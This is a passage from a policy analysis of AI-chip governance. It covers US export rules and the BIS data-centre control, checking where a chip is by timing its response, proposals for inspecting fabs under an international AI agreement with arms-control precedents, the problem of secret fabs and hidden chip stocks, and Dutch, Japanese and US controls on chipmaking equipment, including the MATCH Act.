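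National Law Review's list of required details does not include serial numbers. BIS could learn that 5,000 accelerators went to a company in Malaysia, but an inspector who later found 5,000 of the same model there couldn't tell from the report whether they were the same chips. Adding serial numbers would let BIS trace a smuggled chip back to the last declared owner.

Export licences are a poor substitute for delivery records. Citing House committee documents, 聯合新聞網 reports that Nvidia and AMD applied to export about 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026 and received approval for more than 879,000. It notes that approval doesn't mean the companies had shipped the chips. An analyst who added the approvals to China's supply could count hundreds of thousands of accelerators that never arrived.

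Destination countries can collect their own figures on imported chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS could compare Malaysia's import figures with exporters' reports if the requirement also covers custom accelerators such as TPUs, which a GPU-only requirement would miss. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status in the US export-control system, which gives governments a reason to cooperate.

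Asianet Newsable reported that Taiwan plans to make unauthorised exports of AI chips to China a crime. This would add a check closer to the fab and presumably give Taiwanese customs officers and prosecutors more power to examine shipments. It would be most useful against local smugglers and intermediaries, whom American investigators cannot practically reach. Its effect on a case like Sophgo's would depend on whether the law covers unpackaged dies and on what an exporter must know to be convicted.

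### Who uses the data centre

Knowing which building a chip is in doesn't show who uses it. The November rule's data-centre control therefore depends on the total computing power a data centre provides to companies from Macau or D:5 countries, with a threshold of 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates this with about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At 36,912 TPP each, about 325 of Google's Ironwood TPUs would reach the same total.

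Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting capacity among data centres that share work over a network, because BIS adds their capacity together. The control also covers indirect access, for which A&O Shearman gives the example of a customer outside the listed countries that trains or supplies models for a user inside them. Smaller installations may need a licence too, because, according to Holland & Knight, BIS reads its older rule on chips "for an entity" to include a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

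The biggest change for custody is that the duty continues after delivery. If a foreign data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs authorisation even if the original export was lawful. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in that export. Exporters must warn recipients about the requirement and obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. Data centres already providing such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

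Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt if the exporter files a report. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify. The same accelerators can do both kinds of work, so counting chips or measuring power use wouldn't show whether an operator was complying with the terms of the exemption. BIS would need records of the software the customers ran.

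### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let exporters or governments check where chips are without visiting them. In May 2025, US senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require it in export-controlled chips. Nvidia has developed optional software that can estimate where its chips are.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to respond to a message. A server at a known location sends a random message, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sent the message, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel in both directions. A cautious verifier would allow for faster radio links and use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 750 kilometres. A chip that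 responded to a server in Singapore that quickly could not be in mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, so the result is good evidence that a chip is within a region, as long as nobody has copied its key. It is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from the data centres across the border in Malaysia, and it gives no information about remote users. A chip can't respond if it is switched off or disconnected. It might have been smuggled, but it could also be broken or in a warehouse, so someone would still have to go and look.

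Location checks would not have helped with Sophgo's order. They work on finished chips whose designers have included the necessary key, and TSMC was shipping dies made to a design that matched Huawei's.

### Custom chips that stay with their owners

Accelerators are easier to track when a company such as Google installs its own, because no distributors or resellers handle them. The owner needs to know where each one is to run and repair it. A monitor with access to the owner's records could compare the packages delivered with the chips installed, stored and discarded.

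Stealing such chips is also less attractive. TPUs work in large groups with Google's own networking and software, so a smuggler would find it harder to sell a few of them than the same number of Nvidia GPUs, which fit into standard servers.

However, one company holds nearly all the evidence. Researchers can't easily buy a chip and take it apart, as TechInsights did with Huawei's, so outsiders would have to rely on the owner's figures or rough checks such as electricity use. A government can demand an American company's records, but the November rule doesn't create a general register of custom chips. BIS describes the data-centre control as covering overseas facilities, so TPUs that Google installs in Iowa generate no export report.

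Google also sells TPUs to other companies, so its own inventory no longer accounts for every TPU. Anthropic, for example, has been receiving Ironwood TPUs from Broadcom, and a monitor would also need both companies' delivery records. If Anthropic put its chips in Texas, there would still be no export to report. If it put them in Malaysia, the exemption for American companies could apply, which would require monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company that bought the same TPUs would need a licence, and the exporter would have to ask about the customers of the company's data centres.

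CSIS points out that exporters generally can't see whether a buyer passes chips on. Google is better placed than most sellers to find out, since its customers are likely to need its software and support for years. It could require each TPU to identify itself when it receives an update. Google could then investigate any that stop appearing or turn up under another customer's account. The November rule doesn't appear to require this, so Google and its buyers would have to agree to it in their contracts.

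## Inspecting chip production under an international agreement

If several states agreed to limit AI development, each would want to verify the others' chip production. No state lets foreign inspectors count the AI chips its fabs produce, and no international body has the authority to request a count. The rules described so far are American law, and the information collected under them goes mainly to the American government. China can't learn from BIS how many TPUs Google installs in Iowa. Nor does BIS have the right to enter a fab in Shanghai.

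*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten methods of detecting forbidden data centres and training runs, including fab inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, dated November 2024 but posted online in June 2025) covers similar topics in more depth. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (November 2025) has an article on chip production, with explanatory notes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals, including the three above, by the problem each measure would solve.

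These works agree on a lot, but they are not independent, because Aaron Scher co-wrote two of them and Peter Barnett co-wrote the 2024 survey and the draft agreement.

### The procedure the proposals share

Put together, the proposals describe five steps:

1. Each state declares its fabs, packaging plants and HBM lines. Scher and Thiergart put the number of fabs that make cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20.
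2. Inspectors check that each plant has the capacity it claims, then count wafers and dies as they move through production. Companies document every transfer and every period in storage.
3. Inspectors return regularly or stay permanently, helped by cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees.
4. An international body registers the finished chips and follows them to a declared data centre. Under the draft agreement, states would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.
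5. Any plant that inspectors can't track stops making AI chips until they can.

Few proposals include all five. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that six call for tracking chip production, but only three call for inspecting fabs and only two for capping output. They don't count the draft agreement among the three that call for inspections, presumably because it leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

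A state might also agree to close a fab. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests confirming the closure with satellite images and electricity data. That would work for a fab without power, but one on standby is harder to judge. Its clean rooms need constant filtered air, so it can use a lot of electricity without making any chips. An inspector would have to go inside to see whether wafers were moving.

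### What an inspector could measure

An inspector can learn a good deal about a fab without seeing any customer's design. Wasil and colleagues point out that a fab's lithography machines show what kind of chips it can make, and that the number of machines, or the fab's floor area, sets an upper limit on its output. For example, an EUV machine that exposes 120 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time makes about 69,000 exposures a month. If each wafer needs 20 EUV layers, a reasonable figure for a 3 nm process, the machine can support at most about 3,500 finished wafers a month.

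Die size helps to separate AI chips from phone chips. A wafer holds 64 dies of 800 mm² by the gross-die formula, but about 640 dies of 100 mm², a typical size for a phone processor. An inspector could tell the two wafers apart even in a photograph too blurred to show any circuits. The method would not distinguish a large AI die from a large server processor, and it would miss an accelerator built from many small dies.

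Inspectors would find clearer evidence at the packaging plant. According to Scher and colleagues, current AI chips are recognisable by their large amount of HBM and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. An X-ray of the package would show the memory stacks, but inspectors would need the chip's design or a teardown to identify the circuits.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes checking that new chips don't exceed an agreed level of performance. It notes that foundries can see much of a chip's design. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security has pointed out that a chip's layout is a poor guide to its speed, so testing a few finished chips chosen at random, and taking some of them apart, seems more practical. Wasil and colleagues also propose sampling chips partway through production to check for any monitoring circuits the agreement required.

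Yield is harder to keep secret. Foundries guard their yields closely because a competitor could use them to work out costs. But under the draft agreement, defective AI chips count as working ones until someone certifies their destruction. If inspectors applied that rule to faulty dies, they would know how many dies were good and how many were bad, and could calculate the yield. A foundry could protect itself by reporting combined totals for several products, but this would also make it easier to hide a diversion.

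### What carries over from arms control

The best precedent for monitoring a factory's output is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. It allowed thirteen years of inspections at former production sites, with permanent monitoring at the gates. Inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but they did not go inside the plant.

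Monitoring only the gates would protect a foundry's secrets well, but the method depends on the product being large. One person can carry a box of 25 wafers, enough for about 360 accelerators in the earlier example, so guards at a fab would have to check parcels and staff as well as lorries. They would also have to tell permitted chips from forbidden ones, whereas any missile of the banned class was a violation wherever it was found.

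The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is a better model for day-to-day inspection. It monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras and some 23,000 seals, according to figures Scher and colleagues cite. Each seal has a unique identity and shows whether anyone has opened it. Inspectors could put similar seals on boxes of wafers going from the fab to the packaging plant, and they would have far fewer sites to cover than the IAEA does. The IAEA also advises on the design of new plants to make them easier to inspect. Similar advice would be useful for fabs now, while so many are under construction.

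Nuclear inspectors can detect uranium enrichment, sometimes years later, by wiping surfaces with a cloth and checking it for the tiny particles that enrichment leaves. This technique has no equivalent for chips because they leave no such trace. Scher and Thiergart also warn that lost AI chips would be hard to tell from other computers at a distance.

Chemical weapons inspections are a closer match for commercial chipmaking. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects ordinary factories whose products could also be used in weapons. Its inspectors tour the site, agree on a plan, and then examine the plant and its records. They inspect more closely when a plant handles riskier chemicals. A chip inspectorate could likewise spend most of its time on 3 nm lines and visit 28 nm fabs occasionally.

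The chemical weapons treaty also lets a state demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, though no state had used that power by 2025. The draft agreement copies the idea, with a limit of 20 inspections a year in any one state. The inspected state would have 24 hours to grant access. That is far too little time to remove a lithography machine but enough to hide a box of wafers, although officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

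A bigger weakness is that the inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The draft agreement would therefore let either country veto an inspection of its own territory. The other could still use its own intelligence services, and a veto would arouse suspicion, but inspectors would not be able to enter the building.

Taiwan further complicates inspections because it has most of the world's leading-edge fabs and China doesn't recognise it as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for chips.

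States have usually been slow to accept inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. Soviet objections to on-site inspections also delayed arms control for years. The first agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that a state can use without the other side's permission, known as national technical means. These methods could reveal a new fab being built, but not how many accelerators it made.

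### Where the proposals differ

| Proposal | What it would watch first | New chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Data centres and training runs, beginning with national technical means | Continues, with fab inspections |
| Scher and Thiergart | AI chips, from the fab onward | Continues under monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | Existing and new chips; in production, HBM, logic dies and later steps, plus EUV machines | Continues only where inspectors can track it; a yearly cap is optional |
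| Koopmanschap and Barten | No fixed order, but they consider hidden stocks of existing chips the weakest point | Continues under tracking; a complete halt is the fallback |

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because they expect developers to get better at training one model across many sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each could then do the work of one with 100,000. Satellites would probably find the large site but could miss the small ones, while an inspector at the fab would count the same number of chips in both cases. Most data centres don't contain AI chips, so tracking chips would also let inspectors leave those sites alone, including many that governments regard as sensitive.

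Scher and colleagues want to preserve the benefits of existing AI services, so they would let monitored fabs replace old chips and expand modestly. They would ban production of new AI chips only if tracking proved impossible. A ban would remove the risk that someone diverts new chips, but inspectors would still have to check that fabs had stopped making accelerators, because the same production lines make phone and server chips.

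### Could a state hide a fab?

All these plans assume that nobody can make frontier chips in secret. Scher and Thiergart think tracking critical equipment would probably prevent covert production "for years". Koopmanschap and Barten think secret fabs for frontier chips are infeasible today because they would have to be so large and complex.

Size is the weaker of those two reasons. A secret fab that processed 1,000 wafers a month, less than 1% of what TSMC plans for its 2 nm process alone, could make enough logic dies for about 170,000 accelerators a year with the yield in the earlier example. Even with a yield of 20%, it could make enough for 77,000. The figures below for such a fab are rough estimates based on typical consumption per wafer.

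Electricity use would probably not reveal a secret fab of this size. A large leading-edge fab draws 100 megawatts or more, but at around 3,000 kilowatt-hours per wafer, this one would average about 4 megawatts. Its clean rooms might bring that closer to 10, which is no more than many ordinary factories use.

Its water use would also be unremarkable, at a few hundred cubic metres a day, about what a town of 2,000 people needs. The waste water would contain fluorides and metals, as it does at any chip or display factory. The best hiding place might therefore be inside a fab that already makes ordinary chips, where the pipes, gas deliveries and power lines would not look unusual.

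A secret fab's machines would be much harder to account for. On the earlier assumptions, a single EUV machine could handle all the wafers, but the state would have to get one. ASML has sold only a few hundred, so inspectors could check each one by serial number. If a machine were diverted, its absence from a declared fab would be conspicuous, and it would need spare parts and regular servicing by specialists. The secret fab would also need dozens of other kinds of tools, many of them from a handful of suppliers.

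Chemical orders would be a weaker warning sign. An order for EUV photoresist from an unknown buyer would stand out, but a declared fab could order slightly more than it needed and pass the surplus to an undeclared one. Older fabs also use most of the same gases and acids.

The staff of a secret site could be more revealing. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. An intelligence service could notice if a group of experienced process engineers left TSMC or Samsung and stopped appearing in public. The draft agreement would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, though a state could make it hard for engineers at a secret site to leave.

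Finally, the fab would need memory. At eight stacks each, 170,000 accelerators would use about 1.4 million HBM stacks a year, so the state would have to divert them from a monitored plant or build a secret one. The state could avoid HBM with a design like Cerebras's, but it would have to use much of the silicon's area for memory.

The premise therefore holds for chips that need EUV, but mainly because a few suppliers control the tools. It would fail for a state that could build all its own equipment, even with perfect satellite monitoring.

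### Why hidden chips are the nearer problem

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: controlling the chips in declared data centres, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden existing chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because as algorithms improve, dangerous training will need fewer chips and an agreement will have to cover smaller sites.

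Koopmanschap and Barten report that smaller data centres are harder to detect. Satellites can reliably find those of more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because of their unusual cooling equipment. One automated classifier identified every such site in its test data but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips made worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

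They argue that a secret fab would remain larger and easier to find than the data centres that would matter at the same threshold. That is doubtful at the 10-megawatt level, where the small fab described above would be hard to tell from a data centre by its power use. But the state would also have to hide the chips the fab made. Running a year's output of 170,000 accelerators would take about 480 megawatts, so the state would need nearly 50 hidden sites of 10 megawatts each. Someone who kept existing chips off the register would have to hide the chips but not a fab.

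The difference shrinks over time because AI chips typically have a useful life of a few years. A hidden stock of chips loses value, while a hidden fab could keep making new ones. Undeclared chips would probably be the greater danger when an agreement began, and secret production would matter more each year after that. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves warn against concentrating all research on detection, since progress may be easier on the other two tasks.

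### Older nodes

The claim that secret fabs are infeasible applies to frontier chips, but older processes can also produce useful accelerators, such as the Huawei processors that contained Sophgo's 7 nm dies. A fab can make such dies with DUV machines. ASML and its Japanese competitors have sold many more DUV machines than EUV machines, mostly to fabs with legitimate products, so checking every DUV machine would be much more work.

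Scher and colleagues recognise that China's emerging domestic supply chain already makes some notable AI chips. Under their agreement, inspectors would monitor any plant that might be producing AI chips. The agreement defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nm or better, so inspectors would have to cover many more than 20 fabs. A narrower agreement would be cheaper to run, but 7 nm lines would be an obvious way around it.

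### Declared fabs that misreport

A state might be able to make accelerators secretly in a declared fab instead of building a secret one. If the declared fab processed 100,000 wafers a month, all reported as phone chips, using 1% of them for accelerators would yield as many dies as the small secret fab. Inspectors would find the machines, staff and suppliers where they expected them.

Nuclear inspectors also face this problem. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. A 1% measurement error there would amount to 80 kilograms a year, ten times what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Wafers are easier to account for because they are separate objects that an inspector can count exactly, but it is difficult to know what is on them.

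Cameras that recorded the die pattern on every wafer would reveal if a fab was making large AI dies and declaring them as phone chips. Inspectors could also register the mask sets and compare them with the declared products. Neither check would be enough if the fab made small dies for later assembly into accelerators, so inspectors would also need to track the dies to the packaging plants.

### Leaving with the fabs intact

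Even perfect inspections could fail to protect the other states if one state withdrew from the agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Scher and colleagues worry about a state that joins their agreement, builds up a chip industry as a trusted member and then leaves.

If such a state already had the masks, it could produce its first unmonitored accelerators in four to eight months at normal production speeds. At the same yield as before, a fab processing 100,000 wafers a month could make logic dies for about 1.4 million accelerators a month. Memory and packaging would then limit production, which is another reason to monitor both and to keep stocks of HBM small.

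The draft agreement has two safeguards against this. First, any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the Executive Council, although members could buy AI chips from each other with a presumption of approval. Second, the council could cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap would limit the stock a departing state took with it but not the capacity of its fabs, because a fab that had been making phone chips under the cap could switch to AI chips the day after withdrawal.

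Closing fabs would give much longer warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned both their existing AI chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose not to require this because it would also end the AI services they want to preserve. The equipment rule is therefore the main restraint on future capacity, and it would slow newcomers more than the United States or China, which already have fabs. Scher and Thiergart doubt that shared export controls can be designed to withstand a member that later decides to break them. If a state withdrew, the others' remaining leverage would be the spare parts, servicing and materials that its fabs still needed from abroad.

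## Restricting the equipment needed to build a fab

A state that makes chips in its own fabs doesn't order from TSMC, so the American rules on foundries and their customers don't affect it. But it needs machines to equip those fabs, and parts, software and materials to keep them running. Most of the leading suppliers are in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, which restrict many of these goods, mainly to keep China from making advanced chips. Chinese fabs can still produce 7 nm-class chips, largely with Dutch machines they bought legally.

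### What a fab needs

Besides lithography machines, a fab needs deposition tools to add thin films to the wafer, etching tools to remove material and leave the printed pattern, and inspection tools to find defects and check that the layers line up. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, an older brief from a Georgetown University research centre, treats lithography as the main chokepoint in China's AI chip supply chain and the other tools as secondary ones. Dutch and Japanese companies dominate lithography, and American and Japanese companies dominate the rest, so no government acting alone can cut off all the equipment a fab needs.

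Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines also need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site in China, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute. ASML makes about 90% of immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind, which use a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

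### Three American rules

BIS built the American controls in stages. In October 2022 it required licences for certain tools essential for making advanced chips, and restricted what Americans could do to support advanced chip production in China. In October 2023 it added more tools and extended the licence requirement from China to Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5.

*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect in December 2024, extended controls to more tools and to high-bandwidth memory. It also applied American law to some foreign-made tools, including those containing a chip that nobody could have made without American technology. But BIS exempted shipments from the Netherlands, Japan and several other allies. Companies had asked BIS to identify China's advanced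 fabs, and it responded by adding more names to the Entity List, some with a footnote that extends the licence requirement to foreign-made equipment.

The December 2024 rule also closed a gap in the controls on software. Design programs and some machines work only with a licence key, and BIS clarified that a key is subject to the same controls as the product it unlocks. Fedasiuk and Torres write that the rule restricted software that could reconfigure DUV machines for more advanced chips, but Chinese engineers have reportedly written their own.

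The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 appears to leave all this in place. The changes Holland & Knight list concern chips, data centres, designers and foundries, not fab equipment.

### How the Dutch and Japanese rules differ

The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. It regulates immersion machines by model, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*. ASML has needed a licence to export the NXT:2000i and more advanced models since September 2023, and the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i since September 2024. The Dutch government still approves some NXT:1980i sales to China case by case, and has not published its criteria for deciding which fabs may have one.

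Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool in July 2023. Eleven are for deposition, three are for etching, and the others include immersion lithography machines. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rules name China, and both depend mainly on the type of equipment. American rules also depend on who will use a tool and for what, and they can apply to goods made outside the United States.

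The table shows the rules on exports to China as of early December 2026, but omits many exceptions. "Advanced fabs" are those making chips that meet certain technical thresholds, which for logic chips means 16/14 nm or below.

| What a fab needs | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Restricted | No sales to China | Makes none, but restricts related tools |
| Immersion DUV machines | Restricted for advanced models and advanced fabs | Licence from the NXT:1970i upward; some NXT:1980i sales approved | Licence for advanced models |
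| Older DUV machines | Restricted mainly for advanced fabs and listed companies | Largely unrestricted | Largely unrestricted |
| Deposition and etching | Many tools restricted, and more for advanced fabs | Some deposition tools | Some of both |
| Inspection | Some tools restricted, and more for advanced fabs | Some tools | A few tools |
| Spare parts | Restricted for advanced fabs and listed companies | Narrower controls | Many parts unrestricted |
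| Servicing | Americans need a licence to support advanced fabs | ASML still services machines in China | No general ban |
| Design software | Some programs, and sales to listed companies | Not a major supplier | Not a major supplier |
| Photoresist | EUV resists; others mainly for advanced fabs and listed companies | EUV resists | EUV resists |

The three countries' shared control list covers photoresists for EUV light, which Chinese fabs can't use without EUV machines, but not the ordinary resists for immersion machines. This gap is notable because Japanese companies dominate the photoresist market.

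### Making 7 nm-class chips without EUV

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest half-pitch a lithography machine can print in a single exposure is k₁λ/NA. The half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25. Immersion machines use 193 nm light and have an NA of 1.35, so their theoretical limit is about 36 nm. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* gives 38 nm for the NXT:1980i, so the centres of the lines it prints in one exposure must be at least 76 nm apart.

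The finest wires in a 7 nm-class chip are about 40 nm apart. To print them, the fab can put every second line on one mask and the remaining lines on another. The lines on each mask are then about 80 nm apart, which is wide enough for the lithography machine to print. The fab exposes and etches the first set, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps.

The second set has to line up precisely with the first. The Next Web's *ASML’s $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors* notes that every extra pass gives the layers another chance to drift out of alignment. The NXT:1980i can align two layers to within about 2.5 nm. If the wires and gaps are meant to be 20 nm wide, an error of that size narrows the gap on one side of a wire to 17.5 nm and widens the other to 22.5 nm. Three or four exposures allow still finer patterns, but the errors accumulate. Fabs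 can avoid some of these errors by depositing a film on the sides of the printed lines and using the film as a finer pattern. That takes more deposition and etching, so controls on those tools also make it harder for fabs to work without EUV.

Making a 7 nm chip takes up to 34 patterning steps without EUV, compared with nine with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps for the whole chip, so the 34 presumably cover only its most demanding layers. They estimate that a Chinese fab needs one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC does.

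Yield is also lower, at about 40% compared with the usual 80%, according to industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. For the 5 nm process of SMIC, China's largest foundry, Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20% and costs 40–50% above TSMC's. If a wafer cost 45% more and contained half as many good dies, each good die would cost 2.9 times as much. A foundry competing for customers could hardly charge that much, but a government that wants its own supply can subsidise the extra cost.

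Banning EUV therefore makes advanced chips more expensive but sets no fixed limit on how many a country can produce. The ban may still limit how advanced the chips can be, since each new node needs more exposures. David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the machines they have.

### Machines bought before the rules

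Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 of ASML's immersion machines between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026, of which about 270 were NXT:1980i models. The estimate comes from a September 2026 report by Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan of the Center for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank, as summarised by Lianhe Zaobao. The total excludes foreign-owned fabs in China and includes any machines since retired or re-exported.

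ASML's accounts are the firmest public evidence of sales to China, although they don't say how many immersion machines went there.

| Period | China's share of ASML's system sales | Immersion machines ASML sold worldwide | Estimated NXT:1980i imports by Chinese-owned fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 41% | 129 | 90 |
| 2025 | 33% | 131 | 89 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | – | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% | – | – |

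Tom's Hardware finds the total of 343 plausible, but notes that nobody can reconstruct the yearly import figures from ASML's accounts. Fedasiuk and Torres also arrive at about 90 machines for 2024, by multiplying the 129 machines ASML sold by China's estimated 70% share. The two estimates for 2024 may rest on the same evidence.

Stockpiling probably explains much of the increase. Chinese fabs sped up their purchases after the Netherlands announced its 2023 restrictions, which did not yet cover the NXT:1980i. ASML says the 2024 figure was also high because it was delivering orders delayed by earlier shortages. The lower share in 2026 doesn't prove the buying has stopped, because ASML's system sales also include EUV machines, which go to other countries. Brown and Khan estimate that China still took 60–70% of immersion shipments up to the first quarter of 2026.

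Brown and Khan calculate that one NXT:1980i, in a fab with enough other equipment, could support the production of more than 100,000 accelerators a year, each equivalent to Huawei's Ascend 910C. At that rate, 270 machines could support 27 million a year. Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 such accelerators. Many of the machines make other chips, but potential output is so far above the target that lithography is unlikely to be the main limit today. Yield, memory and shortages of other tools probably matter more.

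The case for restricting lithography rests mostly on what the restrictions would do in the future. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Brown argues that China will learn to make its own deposition and etching tools first, leaving lithography as the limit on its chip production. He estimates that the lithography machines already in China could then support output equal to only about a tenth of American AI chip production through 2035, even if they made nothing else. If imports continued at the 2024–25 rate, China might come close to parity within ten years. Both estimates depend on long-range forecasts of American production, and the near-parity estimate also assumes that China would put AI chips ahead of phones, cars and memory.

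### Other ways around the controls

A fab that is allowed to buy a machine can help a restricted fab get around the controls. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a House committee that Chinese companies obtain NXT:1980i machines for making older kinds of chips, then stockpile the machines or divert them to advanced production lines. According to Brown and Khan, the owner can upgrade the original line, move the machine or its main parts to a restricted fab, or send half-finished wafers from one fab to the other. A licence condition restricting the machine's location would not prevent the owner from sending wafers between fabs.

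Corporate structure creates a similar problem. BIS's rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones would cover many sister fabs, but the agency has extended the rule's suspension until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

Parts are harder to control than complete machines because many of them have other uses. They also help Chinese companies build their own machines. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that a state-backed group in Shanghai plans to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, using critical imported parts, mostly from Japan. Even 20 would be less than a quarter of the yearly imports that Brown and Khan estimate, and the Chinese machines are less reliable than ASML's. Brown doesn't expect China to make enough good machines to expand its AI chip production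 much before the 2030s.

Chinese companies have made faster progress with other tools. The Hindustan Times reports a Bernstein estimate that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

### The MATCH Act

A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would close most of these gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that the original House bill would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China, restrict five named Chinese companies and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls.

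The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. A substitute text offered in the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out this procedure:

1. Within 90 days, government agencies identify the chokepoint equipment and the advanced Chinese fabs. They must consider parts too, such as light sources, optics and the chucks that hold wafers in place.
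2. American diplomats ask allied suppliers to adopt matching controls.
3. After 240 days, the agencies either certify that every supplier country has done so or list those that haven't. The Commerce Department can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. The department then applies American controls to equipment from the countries on the list.

Under this text, American jurisdiction could extend to foreign equipment that contains any controlled American content, or chips presumed to come from American technology. Every modern chipmaking tool contains chips, so nearly all foreign tools would be covered. The law would expire after five years.

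The Senate version keeps the 150 days and allows a conditional extension of up to 90 days, according to Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. Under both versions, companies would need a licence to service machines at designated Chinese fabs, and officials would normally refuse it. Supporters want to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which almost always passes. Congress had not decided by early December.

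### Lost sales and lost servicing

The MATCH Act would cost ASML $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue by the usual estimate, but IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales is at risk. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and for a larger share at Applied Materials and Japan's Tokyo Electron. These sales help pay for the research that keeps the companies ahead of Chinese rivals. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would also speed up China's development of competing technology.

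Moolenaar, the House China committee's chairman, replies that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out anyway. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that China made lithography a priority before the American controls began, which partly supports him. But a Chinese fab that can buy from ASML has little commercial reason to struggle with a worse domestic machine, and a ban would give local toolmakers customers with no alternative. Dassen is therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size is much less certain because local suppliers have already gained so much ground under the existing rules.

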